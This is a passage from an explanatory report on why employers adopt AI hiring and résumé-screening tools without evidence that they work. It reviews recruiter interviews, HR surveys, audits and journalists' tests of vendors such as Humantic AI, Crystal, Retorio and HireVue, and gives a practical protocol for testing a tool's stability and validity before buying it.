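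Recent interviews provide some evidence that recruiters don't look at what AI tools reject. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. One used an internal AI tool for initial screening and saw no need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15 percent of applicants an AI agent had approved. In such cases, employers get no feedback on the tool's rejections, because nobody reads the rejected applications or sees those applicants at work. The recruiters nevertheless felt in control of their hiring. The study included only recruiters who used generative AI, and only a few percent of the people the researchers approached took part, so the interviews can't show how common the habit is.

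### Buyers lack expertise and copy other firms

*How to Evaluate*, a guide produced by the CHRO Association, a membership body for chief human resource officers, and SIOP's charitable foundation, gives the second explanation. It says that organisations often can't vet AI tools, so they trust vendors and follow their peers. The guide cites no survey for this. Specialists in employment testing wrote the guide, and their profession gains work if employers follow its advice to consult such specialists.

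Surveys show that many HR staff know little of the research on selection. Colbert, Brown and Rynes (2002), in *HR professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*, found that practitioners had far less faith in intelligence and personality tests than the research justified. Nearly two decades later, Fisher, Risavy and colleagues, in *Selection Myths*, gave 453 HR practitioners in the United States and Canada ten statements about selection, all false according to the research. About 70 percent of these practitioners had a say in choosing tests. Eight of the statements came from the 2002 survey, and the new group did significantly worse than the old one on four of them and better on two. In the new group, 22 percent believed that a skilled handwriting analyst could help predict job performance.

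HR certificates, more education and more years in the job didn't seem to improve people's scores. Those who said they regularly conducted validity studies did worse on seven of the ten statements, though Fisher and colleagues point out that respondents may not have meant by "validity study" what a psychologist would mean. Every statement was false, so some people may also have marked a few as true because they expected a mixture. Even so, a buyer who hears from another employer that it has "validated" a tool should ask what that employer did.

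The same survey asked how much of the variation in job performance an employer can predict at the time of hiring, and the average answer was 60 percent. Taken literally, that implies a correlation of about 0.77, because the share of variation explained is the correlation squared. Tippins and colleagues say psychologists become highly sceptical at about that level. A tool with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 percent of the variation. The survey's scale ran from "absolutely no way to predict" to "a perfect science", so many respondents were probably not thinking of squared correlations, but they clearly thought employers could predict a lot.

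High expectations can put an honest vendor at a disadvantage. The psychologist Scott Highhouse, in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), cites research in which people were more optimistic about an unknown chance of success than about a known low one. He suggests this may be why employers like selection methods that are hard to evaluate, such as a feeling that someone "fits". By the same logic, a vendor that publishes a correlation of 0.3 could lose the sale to one that publishes nothing, though this is an inference from research on other kinds of decision.

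The best measurement of employers copying each other's hiring methods comes from a Swiss study, *Reasons for being selective when choosing personnel selection procedures* (König, Klehe and colleagues, 2010). It started from institutional theory, a branch of sociology which holds that organisations act partly to appear legitimate and, when unsure what to do, imitate organisations that already look respectable. The researchers asked 506 HR managers which selection methods their organisations had used in the previous 18 months. Each manager then rated up to four of five methods, some that the organisation used and some that it didn't. The five were semi-structured interviews, ability tests, personality tests, assessment centres (exercises in front of several assessors) and handwriting analysis.

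The researchers then calculated how strongly each rating went with use of the method:

| Perceived quality of the method | Odds ratio for use |
|---|---|
| Applicants react well to it | 3.11 |
| It costs little money and time | 3.03 |
| Many other organisations use it | 2.39 |
| It predicts job performance | 1.60 |
| It helps to promote the organisation | 1.35 |
| It is legally safe | 1.24 |

An odds ratio shows how much the odds of using a method rise with each extra point on the five-point rating scale. If the probability that an organisation uses a method is 50 percent, one more point for being common raises it to about 70 percent, while one more point for predicting performance raises it to about 62 percent.

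Validity therefore mattered to these managers, though less than popularity, cost or applicants' reactions. But this was validity as the managers perceived it, and they need not have seen a study. About 19 percent of their organisations used ability tests, which König and colleagues regard as probably the most predictive method, and 16 percent used handwriting analysis, which has almost no predictive value. A buyer who accepts an AI tool without evidence may sincerely believe that it works.

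The survey is limited as an explanation of AI purchases because it predates the current products. It also recorded ratings and use at the same time, so managers may have rated a method highly because they already used it. For a master's thesis, *Personnel Selection Practice in South Africa*, Buley (2025) asked 62 HR practitioners there similar questions. Popularity again came out near the top, this time alongside legal defensibility. The result is tentative with so few respondents, but the findings from both countries suggest that employers copy each other.

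The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure in connection with AI. A director of recruitment said that every company would become an AI company and that those not using it would die. One recruiter's employer had made greater use of AI in every department a corporate goal for the coming year. Another recruiter said that "the company is asking us to use it". Recruiters in that position have not chosen the tool and have little to gain by questioning it. The speed of adoption adds to the pressure. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) quotes SHRM figures showing that the share of US organisations using AI for HR tasks rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025.

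Buyers who ask questions may not get useful answers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a 23-question form about AI products that US state and local governments send to vendors. They interviewed 19 people and examined 39 completed forms, which covered many kinds of AI systems, not specifically hiring tools. Agencies wanted to use the forms to check products before buying them, but vendors often treated them as marketing or a harmless formality. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that an agency would need. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks that vendors have filled it in and leaves each agency to judge the content. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the form useful for starting a conversation, but an agency buying a hiring tool needs to include someone who can read a validation study.

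### Buyers are paying for speed

Reading 1,000 résumés at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, most of a recruiter's working week. Software is far faster, and the buyer can see the time saved within days.

König and colleagues note that the costs of a selection method come well before its benefits, and that people generally give more weight to what comes first. A structured interview takes work to design now and brings better staff later, whereas a fast filter benefits the buyer almost at once. Cost was one of the three strongest factors in their survey, which gives this explanation some empirical support. The explanation also fits recruiters' working conditions. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) reports on a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers, who said that recruiters typically make decisions with little time for detailed review.

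For an employer that wants only speed, validity evidence is irrelevant, because a filter is equally fast whether or not it works. Checking the results also takes time, and a recruiter who rereads all 1,000 résumés has saved none. But reading a sample of 100 rejected résumés would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes and would at least reveal gross errors. The wish for speed therefore explains why employers don't reread every résumé, but not why they would check none.

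The savings may also be smaller than buyers expect. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Applicants' use of AI had increased the number of irrelevant applications, and some recruiters spent time looking for signs that software had written an application. Some also reported higher staff turnover after poor matches. These accounts are recollections, unsupported by time sheets or personnel data. If they are typical, speed does more to explain why employers buy a tool than why they keep it, and pressure from senior management may better explain why they keep it.

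### A statement about bias stands in for evidence

A company lawyer who reviews a hiring tool will want to know whether it could lead to a discrimination claim. A vendor can answer with a bias audit, which measures differences between groups but not whether high scorers do the job better. Because the audit contains percentages and looks like a test report, a manager who opens the purchase file a year later may take it as proof that somebody tested whether the tool works.

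Such statements are easy to find. Raghavan and colleagues checked vendors' websites and saw far more attention to bias than to validity, and Josh Bersin described a similar imbalance to SHRM. These observations show what vendors offer, but not whether buyers mistake it for validity evidence.

The Swiss survey is some evidence against such a mistake. HR managers' answers about whether a method was legally safe and whether it predicted performance formed separate patterns, so they could tell the two apart when asked about each. But nobody puts the two questions side by side in an ordinary purchase. Legal safety had the weakest link with use in Switzerland, where lawsuits over selection methods are rare. König and colleagues cite an international comparison in which the legal environment had a large effect on the work of organisational psychologists only in Canada, South Africa and the United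 States. Buley's South African result fits that pattern. If buyers do accept legal safety in place of evidence of validity, they probably do so most often in countries like these.

Some recruiters also see fairness as a reason to use AI. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study hoped to get "past the biases of my recruiters". Another had been reluctant to hire an applicant because a member of her team knew the person. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home assessment, and the recruiter hired her. The recruiter concluded that it was important that ChatGPT was "not biased". The take-home assessment was better evidence than the shortlist, which showed only that one prejudice had not affected the software's choice in one case.

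The *How to Evaluate* guide even lists equal results across groups as a red flag when they come from a lack of validity.

### The AI label may persuade

Buyers are often said to be dazzled by technology. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, quote a warning by the psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic and colleagues that "shiny new talent identification objects often bamboozle recruiters". This is an expert opinion, which researchers could test directly by describing the same product to two groups of HR managers, calling it AI for only one group, and asking both how well it predicts performance.

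There is some indirect evidence that some buyers value AI features without knowing how well they work. The evaluators of Montana's recruiting system praised its AI features without recording how well they worked. Managers who tell their staff to "use more AI" are asking for a kind of technology rather than a result. Customer lists can add to the appeal. Rhea and colleagues looked at two products that infer personality from résumés and social media profiles. Humantic AI named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal claimed 90 percent of the Fortune 500. Neither vendor said how many of these companies used its product for hiring rather than sales.

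Other evidence suggests that the AI label puts people off. HR professionals remain wary of using AI to judge applicants, according to SHRM, and some vendors have stopped analyzing faces and tone of voice to win them back. Talent Select AI played the technology down, saying that its product "just happens to use AI". Applicants are wary too. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Since applicants' reactions mattered most in the Swiss survey, the label should discourage many employers, unless they have so many applicants that they don't mind losing some.

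Older research makes the popularity of scoring software more puzzling, because it found that managers and HR professionals tended to favor conversation with candidates over tests. Highhouse describes an experiment in which retail managers made hypothetical hiring decisions. They gave more weight to a trait when an unstructured interview had measured it than when a written test had. In a survey of 206 HR professionals, large majorities agreed that tests were effective, but equally large majorities thought they could learn more from an informal chat and could "read between the lines" to see who was suitable. Highhouse attributes this to the beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible and that experience makes people good at it.

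Buyers who trust their own judgment over an algorithm's may still accept AI tools, partly because the tools seem to leave them more of the decision than a written test does. The software summarises an interview or suggests a ranking, and the recruiter still appears to decide. The recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study said repeatedly that AI made no real decisions, yet they used it to write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and to summarise the answers. If so, the way a product fits into recruiters' work would matter more than whether it is called "AI".

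### Not knowing can seem safer

A validation study can give rejected applicants evidence against the employer. Suppose an employer finds that its tool's scores have a correlation of 0.05 with job performance and that the tool passes one ethnic group at a much lower rate than others. If rejected applicants sue, their lawyers may demand the study. An employer that never carried one out has no report to hand over. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing the tool, or suggest testing it only in a way that keeps the results confidential.

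The logic is clear, but there is little evidence for it in hiring. The closest evidence is about vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk limited what AI vendors were willing to disclose to public agencies, as did competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret their answers. This finding is about disclosure and doesn't show that employers avoid testing, since a company can test a product thoroughly and keep the results to itself.

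The *How to Evaluate* guide advises the opposite, that employers learn about group differences in advance so they can anticipate legal exposure. If a tool has adverse impact, the guide says, a vendor's studies from other organisations won't be a sufficient defence. An employer that doesn't find out is therefore relying on nobody ever challenging the tool, which may work while applicants don't know that software rejected them. New York City's law on hiring software can also reward employers for not looking closely, because it gives them some discretion over whether it covers their tools.

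### The case for buying anyway

The best defence of buying a hiring tool without validity evidence is that employers have also rarely validated the usual alternative, a recruiter skimming résumés. An employer that demands a validation study for the software but not for the recruiter is applying a double standard.

The human alternative to these tools may be quite poor. Highhouse cites research showing that interviewers in unstructured interviews agree so little that their judgments could account for at most 10 percent of the variation in job performance, equal to a correlation of about 0.32. The 2025 interviews suggest that AI has made matters worse by undermining recruiters' trust in applications. Some recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they were falling back on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks". One treated bold type in a résumé as a "yellow flag" for AI writing.

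A filter also has advantages that don't depend on a validation study. It is cheap, and fatigue doesn't affect it. If it uses fixed rules, it treats identical applications the same way, though a large language model may give slightly different scores to the same résumé. It can also store every score, so the employer can check later whether the scores predicted anything, which isn't possible with a recruiter's unrecorded impressions.

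AI has improved a hiring process in at least one large experiment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Among the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and made the decisions, so the result supports using AI to conduct interviews in a similar setting but provides little evidence about a filter that rejects people based on its own score.

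The case for accepting a tool without validity evidence is strongest for the first cut in a very large pool. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places would need about 333 hours to give each one two minutes, and it must reject almost everyone on little information. On this argument, the buyer has little to lose by using a filter. The employer gains if the filter has even a weak positive correlation with performance. If the correlation is zero, the filter does no worse than a lottery, and the employer can still assess the remaining applicants properly.

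But a filter can also produce a worse shortlist than random selection would. For example, a filter that rewards close matches to the wording of the advertisement may favour people who had a chatbot copy that wording into their résumés, which would make the shortlist worse if those people are weaker than average. A lottery costs nothing and has no built-in preference for any group, so anyone who pays for a filter ought to have some reason to think it will choose better than a lottery.

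Buying a filter without validity evidence is reasonable when it replaces a hurried skim of applications, its criteria are obviously connected to the work, such as a required nursing licence or a minimum level of German, and a better assessment follows. The employer should also monitor selection rates, avoid a long contract and keep the scores for a later study, so that the purchase serves as a trial and the lack of evidence is temporary.

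The argument for a quick filter fails if the software replaces something better, such as a work sample or a structured interview with agreed scoring. It also fails if the score alone decides the outcome for people who would otherwise have had a proper assessment, or if one group passes much less often, because the tool then does real harm for an unproven benefit. The argument weakens every year, since an employer with enough applicants to justify the filter is also collecting the data for a study. One that hires 100 people a year into the same job can't cite a lack of evidence for long. A firm that hires two people a year has a better excuse, but it also has fewer résumés to read and less need for the filter.

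### When many employers use the same filter

Comparing a tool with a human recruiter overlooks the effect of several employers using the same tool. Suppose that every screening method wrongly rejects 30 percent of suitable applicants, and that 1,000 suitable people each apply to five employers. If each employer has its own recruiters and their mistakes are unrelated, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent, which is two or three of the 1,000 people. If all five employers use the same filter with the same settings, it makes the same mistakes each time, and 300 people are rejected by all five.

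Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases. The extra harm falls on applicants, because consistency that is useful within one firm harms them when it extends across a whole labour market. A company could not detect this harm in its own hiring data, however carefully it looked, because doing so requires data from several employers.

Real markets lie between these extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes overlap. Vendors often adapt their tools to each client, as pymetrics did, although it reused applicants' game records across applications. General-purpose language models could increase the overlap. ChatGPT was among the tools that 14 of Surati and colleagues' 22 recruiters discussed. Two recruiters who give the same model different instructions may get different rankings, so a shared supplier doesn't prove that the mistakes are shared.

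An employer also has a selfish reason to care. If it uses the same filter as its competitors, they all make offers to the same top-ranked applicants, some of whom will turn it down, while 300 suitable applicants are looking for work. A firm that assessed those 300 by another sound method could hire good people its competitors had missed, but it would first have to find out that its own filter was rejecting them.

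## Testing a product before buying it

An employer can find some of a hiring tool's mistakes without seeing its code or training data, by submitting test applications and comparing the scores. The score should barely change when the employer alters something irrelevant to the job, such as saving a résumé as a Word file instead of a PDF. It should fall if the employer removes something relevant, such as the nursing licence from an application for a nursing post.

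These comparisons need no data on job performance, so a buyer can make them before signing a contract. They can reveal that a tool is defective but not that it picks good workers.

### Why an unstable score predicts poorly

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. Measures of job performance contain error too, because two managers may rate the same employee differently. The ceiling on the correlation, given earlier for the score's reliability alone, is therefore lower once both reliabilities count:

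*r*<sub>score, performance</sub> ≤ √(*R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>performance</sub>)

Each *R* is a reliability between 0 and 1. Random error widens the spread of both the scores and the ratings, but it doesn't make them move together. The measured correlation therefore equals the correlation between the true values times the square root in the formula, and the correlation between the true values can't be more than 1.

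Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.4 with performance, a tool measures the trait with a reliability of 0.25, and managers' ratings of performance have a reliability of 0.5. A study comparing the tool's scores with those ratings would find a correlation of about 0.14. The noisy ratings make the tool look worse than it is. With perfect ratings, the study would find 0.2, which is still half of what a perfectly reliable tool would achieve. That remaining gap comes from the tool's own unreliability, and it means the employer would, on average, hire weaker performers than it would with a perfectly reliable tool.

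The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to each other, and it gives only the maximum possible correlation. A reliability of 0.25 would allow a correlation of up to 0.5 with perfectly measured performance, so instability alone doesn't prove that a tool is useless.

Psychologists' standard for decisions about individuals is much higher than the formula's. Rhea and colleagues quote a textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein, in which a reliability of 0.80 is acceptable for comparing groups, but 0.90 is the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and 0.95 is desirable. Even at a reliability of 0.90, if scores follow a bell curve and the top half pass, about 14 of every 100 people who pass would fail on a second measurement. The number would be about 10 at 0.95 and about 20 at 0.80.

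### An audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Between November 2020 and September 2021, Rhea and colleagues tested two products that estimated personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. One of them, Humantic AI, also accepted Twitter accounts. Both scored four traits from a model called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five, personality traits that psychologists have studied far more. An employer could describe an ideal candidate and have the software rank applicants by how closely they matched.

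The publisher of DiSC advised against using it to screen applicants. Crystal advertised 80 percent accuracy and Humantic AI advertised 80 to 100 percent, with little or no explanation of how they had measured it.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. They made several versions of each résumé, changing only one feature at a time where possible, and submitted them through ordinary subscriptions that cost about $3,000 in total. For each trait, they calculated a rank correlation, which compares how the applicants ranked in one version with how they ranked in another. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits.

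| What changed | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; same résumé scored again at once | Above 0.95 | Identical scores |
| Nothing; same résumé scored a month later | 0.962 to 0.998 | Identical scores |
| File format | 0.982 to 0.998 (PDF and Word) | 0.822 to 0.918 (PDF and plain text) |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | 0.077 to 0.688 | Not tested |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | −0.310 to 0.297 | 0.233 to 0.526 |
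| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.225 to 0.768 | 0.531 to 0.868 |

Crystal could score the same résumé very differently depending on its file format. Two students' steadiness scores rose from around 30 to around 60 when their résumés were submitted as PDFs instead of plain text, and two others' scores fell by about as much. A buyer who only submitted the same file twice would have seen identical scores and thought Crystal perfectly reliable.

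The gap between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is more serious, because both vendors let employers rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn. The vendors claimed that their products detect a personality behind the writing, so the scores should hold up even though people write differently on LinkedIn. Humantic AI's range in that row comes from only 27 students, whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. In a group that small, a correlation of −0.310 could easily occur by chance even if the true correlation were zero.

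Rhea and colleagues had to separate out those 27 because when a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI permanently connected the two. The researchers then submitted a page that was blank except for the email address, and Humantic AI returned the personality profile it had produced before. In one case, it connected a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of somebody the student had listed as a reference.

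A correlation can also miss a fault that affects everyone equally. If a tool scored every résumé ten points lower in Word than in PDF, the applicants would rank in the same order in both formats and the correlation would be 1, but anyone who used Word would be at a disadvantage. So the researchers also checked whether scores shifted overall. They found no such shift in Crystal, but adding a LinkedIn link shifted several of Humantic AI's trait scores.

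The audit used a small group of students who were similar to one another, and some comparisons involved scores produced about four months apart, during which Humantic AI may have changed its software. The company's staff noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, and they say they can't rule out that the company changed something in response. They tested the personality scores but not the match scores that employers would use to rank candidates, and they had no data on anyone's job performance.

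They nevertheless concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That conclusion rests on the professional reliability standard of 0.90, which both products missed by a wide margin on inputs that the vendors treated as interchangeable. The ceiling formula alone doesn't prove it. Crystal's lowest correlation between résumés and LinkedIn profiles was 0.233. If both sources measure the same trait, at least one of them has a reliability no higher than that, which limits its correlation with performance to about 0.48, and many useful selection methods have lower correlations. Missing the 0.90 standard is still a good reason not to rely on the scores as they stood in 2021, though either company may have rebuilt its software since.

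### An interview in German and a bookshelf

Journalists have run smaller tests that are easier to copy. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, published in July 2021, the reporter Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job through two products, Curious Thing and MyInterview. In Curious Thing's automated phone interview, she first answered normally in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competence. She then answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She scored 6 again when she repeated the interview in German.

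The tool's scores were consistent but wrong, so testing only for repeatability would have missed the fault. The tool did lower her score, and an employer with a pass mark of 7 would have rejected her. But a score of 6 suggests moderate English, and her answers contained no English. Rhea and colleagues, whose team included Schellmann, mention a similar result for answers in Chinese, but the magazine's article covers only German. Curious Thing's co-founder replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable".

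MyInterview rated the same German reading a 73 percent match for the job, which put Schellmann in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply. Its transcript turned her German into meaningless English, including the phrase "Secure location, mesons the first half gamma". A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software inferred personality traits from her voice, not from what she said. The psychologist Fred Oswald told MIT Technology Review that intonation can't be used as data for hiring.

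In Welcome to the Jungle's interview *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI that control your next job* (2024), Schellmann recalled another video interview in which she answered every question with "I love teamwork" and still scored fairly well. She said vendors had told her their software would show an error message if it couldn't understand an applicant. Tests like hers, which she described as neither comprehensive nor academic, can show that a tool lacks a basic safeguard, because a competent screener shouldn't score an answer it can't understand. One person's results can't show how often a tool fails.

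Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, ran a larger experiment on video interviews, published in February 2021. They tested commercial software from the Munich start-up Retorio that inferred the Big Five traits from applicants' voices, words, gestures and faces. According to *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's handbook on its methods, the team made several hundred clips. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. Video producers also altered existing recordings of a diverse group of people so that each pair of clips differed in only one feature.

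Editing a recording is a stronger test than having an actress repeat a performance, because she can't repeat it exactly and a small difference in her scores might come from her delivery. If a tester adds a bookshelf behind a recorded speaker, the words, voice and expression stay the same.

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* summarises the results. The software rated the actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian man as much more conscientious and less neurotic with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than with a plain wall. When the journalists darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the vendor said its software analysed voices.

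One explanation is that such models learn from images of people paired with personality labels, and pick up any features that happen to correlate with those labels. Undergraduates who built a demonstration version called the Personality Machine reported in a press release carried by Lab Manager that these models often rely on irrelevant properties of an image, such as its brightness. They based their toy model on what they believed companies used, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that Retorio's software worked the same way.

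Retorio answered that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is true of human interviewers, but it's a weak defence of a product sold as more objective. Its co-founder also told MIT Technology Review that the software assisted people and was "not an automatic filter". Retorio has since moved towards a different market, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an AI coaching platform on which employees practise sales, service and leadership conversations.

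### How HireVue dropped facial analysis

Only the vendor can run some tests. Measuring how much facial expressions add to a prediction, for example, requires training the model with and without them and comparing both versions' predictions with data on job performance. HireVue, which had sold facial analysis for years, eventually published figures of this kind.

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. HireVue claimed to measure applicants' "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", among other things. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue denied breaking the law.

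According to SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 but did not announce this until January 2021. HireVue (2021) said it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments because software had become much better at analysing language and images no longer added significantly to the results.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact, where smiling might matter. As published, these percentages can't be converted into correlations, but they are tiny for what a lawyer at EPIC called "a keystone feature" of the product HireVue was marketing.

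Public criticism mattered too. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that facial analysis had added some value but "wasn't worth the concern". On the same day, HireVue released an outside audit of bias and fairness in one type of assessment for early-career applicants. HireVue presented its decision on facial analysis as separate from the audit, so the audit should not be credited with it.

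HireVue kept scoring what applicants said. In 2021 Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the model and that the company was checking them for bias. Other vendors continued with video. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) named Retorio and MyInterview as companies "stepping in to fill [HireVue's] shoes". HireVue still sells machine-scored interviews. In *How to make a great first impression at a job interview*, a post on the company's website, Zuloaga (2025) says that machine learning turns recorded interviews into "validated pre-hire assessments".

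A buyer can ask any vendor for the figures HireVue produced, which show how much each kind of data adds to the prediction, for which job and against what outcome. If the vendor can't say how much voice or facial data contributes, the buyer should ask for a version without it. That version would base its predictions on fewer irrelevant features, and the employer would hold less sensitive data.

### Testing current résumé screeners

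The same method works on products that use large language models, which can introduce new sources of variation. A language model may choose its words partly at random, so two runs on the same résumé can produce different scores. A vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. If the software reads several résumés in one request, their order may affect the ranking, which a buyer can check by resubmitting them in a different order.

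Besides submitting identical résumés to Manatal and Talenteria, Privacy International used other methods that buyers can copy. One is to submit two résumés, one written by AI and filled with generic keywords from the job description, the other written by a person and giving specific examples of experience. If the AI-written résumé scores higher, the tool is rewarding applicants for repeating the job description.

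Privacy International also tested Manatal by changing the job instead of the applicant. Its staff added or removed requirements, such as proficiency in one of six languages, and looked at the new list of recommended candidates after each change. An employer that adds German as a requirement should see German speakers move up the list and the order of the other applicants stay much the same.

Software can automate much of this work. *Is my AI Recruiting biased?*, a 2026 PyCon DE talk, presented a testing tool that uses synthetic and altered applications and can run as part of a company's routine software checks. This approach suits a large employer with its own developers, while a smaller employer can use a spreadsheet.

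### A test for one working day

The buyer needs a trial account with the settings it intends to use, and 50 résumés for one real job. The résumés should vary about as much as those in a normal applicant pool, because a mixture of brilliant and hopeless candidates would make any tool look stable. To avoid sending real applicants' data to a company it hasn't yet hired, the buyer can use old résumés volunteered by employees or invent some.

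Each résumé needs five versions, which makes 250 files. Every file should have its own invented name and email address. Otherwise, the software may recognise the person and return a stored score, as Humantic AI did. The vendor shouldn't know which files belong together.

| Version | What should happen | Stop the purchase if |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives the score for comparison | |
| Exact copy | Score stays the same | Correlation with the original is below 0.90 |
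| Same text in another file format | Score stays the same | Correlation is below 0.90, or the average score shifts noticeably |
| Same facts in a different layout and wording | Score barely changes | Correlation is below 0.90, or the average score shifts noticeably |
| One essential qualification deleted | Score falls | Fewer than 45 of the 50 scores fall |

The buyer should add five nonsense applications, such as an encyclopedia article or one sentence repeated for a page, and leave them out of the correlations. The software should reject or flag all of them. If any reaches the interview list, the buyer should pause the purchase until the vendor explains and fixes the fault.

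At one minute per file, submitting everything takes a little over four hours, which leaves two people the rest of the day to prepare the versions and calculate the correlations with a spreadsheet's built-in function. For each harmless version, the buyer should also count how many applicants change from pass to fail, or fail to pass, compared with the original, since managers will understand that number more easily than a correlation.

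A test on 50 résumés is imprecise near the limit. A tool with a true reliability of 0.90 would usually score between 0.83 and 0.94, so if the result is just under 0.90, the buyer should test another 50 résumés before deciding. A result below 0.80 doesn't need a second test, because a tool with a true reliability of 0.90 would score that low only about once in 200 tests. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in the average score is too large to attribute to chance. The requirement of 45 out of 50 is a judgement, but it isn't harsh, since Claude Sonnet 4 achieved the equivalent of 48 out of 50 in Castleman and colleagues' study. The buyer should write down all these limits before seeing any scores, to avoid loosening them after an impressive demonstration.

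Video tools need a smaller version of the test. Ten volunteers can each record one set of answers, and an editor can then change the background, darken the picture and lower the sound quality. Ten people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but enough to show whether a bookshelf in the background changes scores as much as it did in Bavaria. Each volunteer should also record one interview in a language the tool doesn't support.

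A buyer can't properly test a hiring game in one day, because a person who plays twice in an afternoon has had practice by the second time. The buyer should instead ask the vendor for results from people who played again weeks later, or have 50 of its own employees play twice, weeks apart.

If the employer buys the tool, it should keep the 250 files and submit them again after every major update. The versions already exist, so the second test takes about half a day, and it can reveal a change in the scoring that the vendor never announced.

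## Running a validation study

To find out whether a tool's scores predict good work, an employer has to compare them with how well people did the job. Suppose a call centre receives 2,000 applications a year, hires 200 customer service agents and is considering software that scores recorded interviews. It could run a validation study itself, preferably with a psychologist who specialises in selection, or rely on the vendor's. Both studies need the same steps, so a buyer who knows them can check whether the vendor skipped any.

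The Uniform Guidelines, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), contain technical standards for validation studies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently these, has gone to the White House for review. The steps of a validation study would still be sound research practice if the guidelines were rescinded.

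### Analysing the job

The work starts with a list of what agents do. Someone watches them, interviews them and their supervisors, and records how much time each task takes, how hard it is and how much damage a mistake does. At the call centre, this might show that agents spend most of their day on billing disputes and that a wrong refund does more damage than a slow call.

A vendor's report may give only a job title, such as "customer service representative". Some people with that title sell phone contracts and others calm angry customers, so a buyer can't tell whether the study applies to its own vacancy. The buyer has the same problem with a single correlation for "employees in 12 roles". The Uniform Guidelines allow a study to combine jobs that involve substantially the same major work behaviours, and the vendor should justify the combination in its report.

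### Choosing an outcome

The call centre could measure refund errors, the share of problems solved on the first call, absences, length of service or supervisors' ratings. Employers have often treated the choice of outcome as an afterthought. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), psychologists had produced hundreds of predictive studies by the middle of the twentieth century, and it was becoming clear that they took much more care over the tests than over the outcomes.

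Length of service is an easy outcome to count, but a poor agent may stay for years because she can't find another job. Supervisors' ratings cover more of the job but depend on the rater. A second rater is worth adding, because if one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of two independent supervisors' ratings has a reliability of about 0.67. Supervisors need to rate agents without seeing the tool's scores, because one who knows that the tool gave a new agent 92 out of 100 may rate her more generously, which would make the tool seem to have predicted her performance.

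If a vendor's report uses terms such as "success" or "quality of hire", the buyer should ask for the rating form and the instructions given to raters. The buyer should also ask how many outcomes the vendor tried. If a useless tool is compared with 20 outcomes that are unrelated to one another, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one comparison will be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

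### Predicting past hiring decisions

Some models are trained on an employer's past hiring decisions instead of on job performance, so they learn what recruiters liked. Decisions provide more data, because all 2,000 applicants were hired or rejected, while only 200 have a performance record, which takes months to build up.

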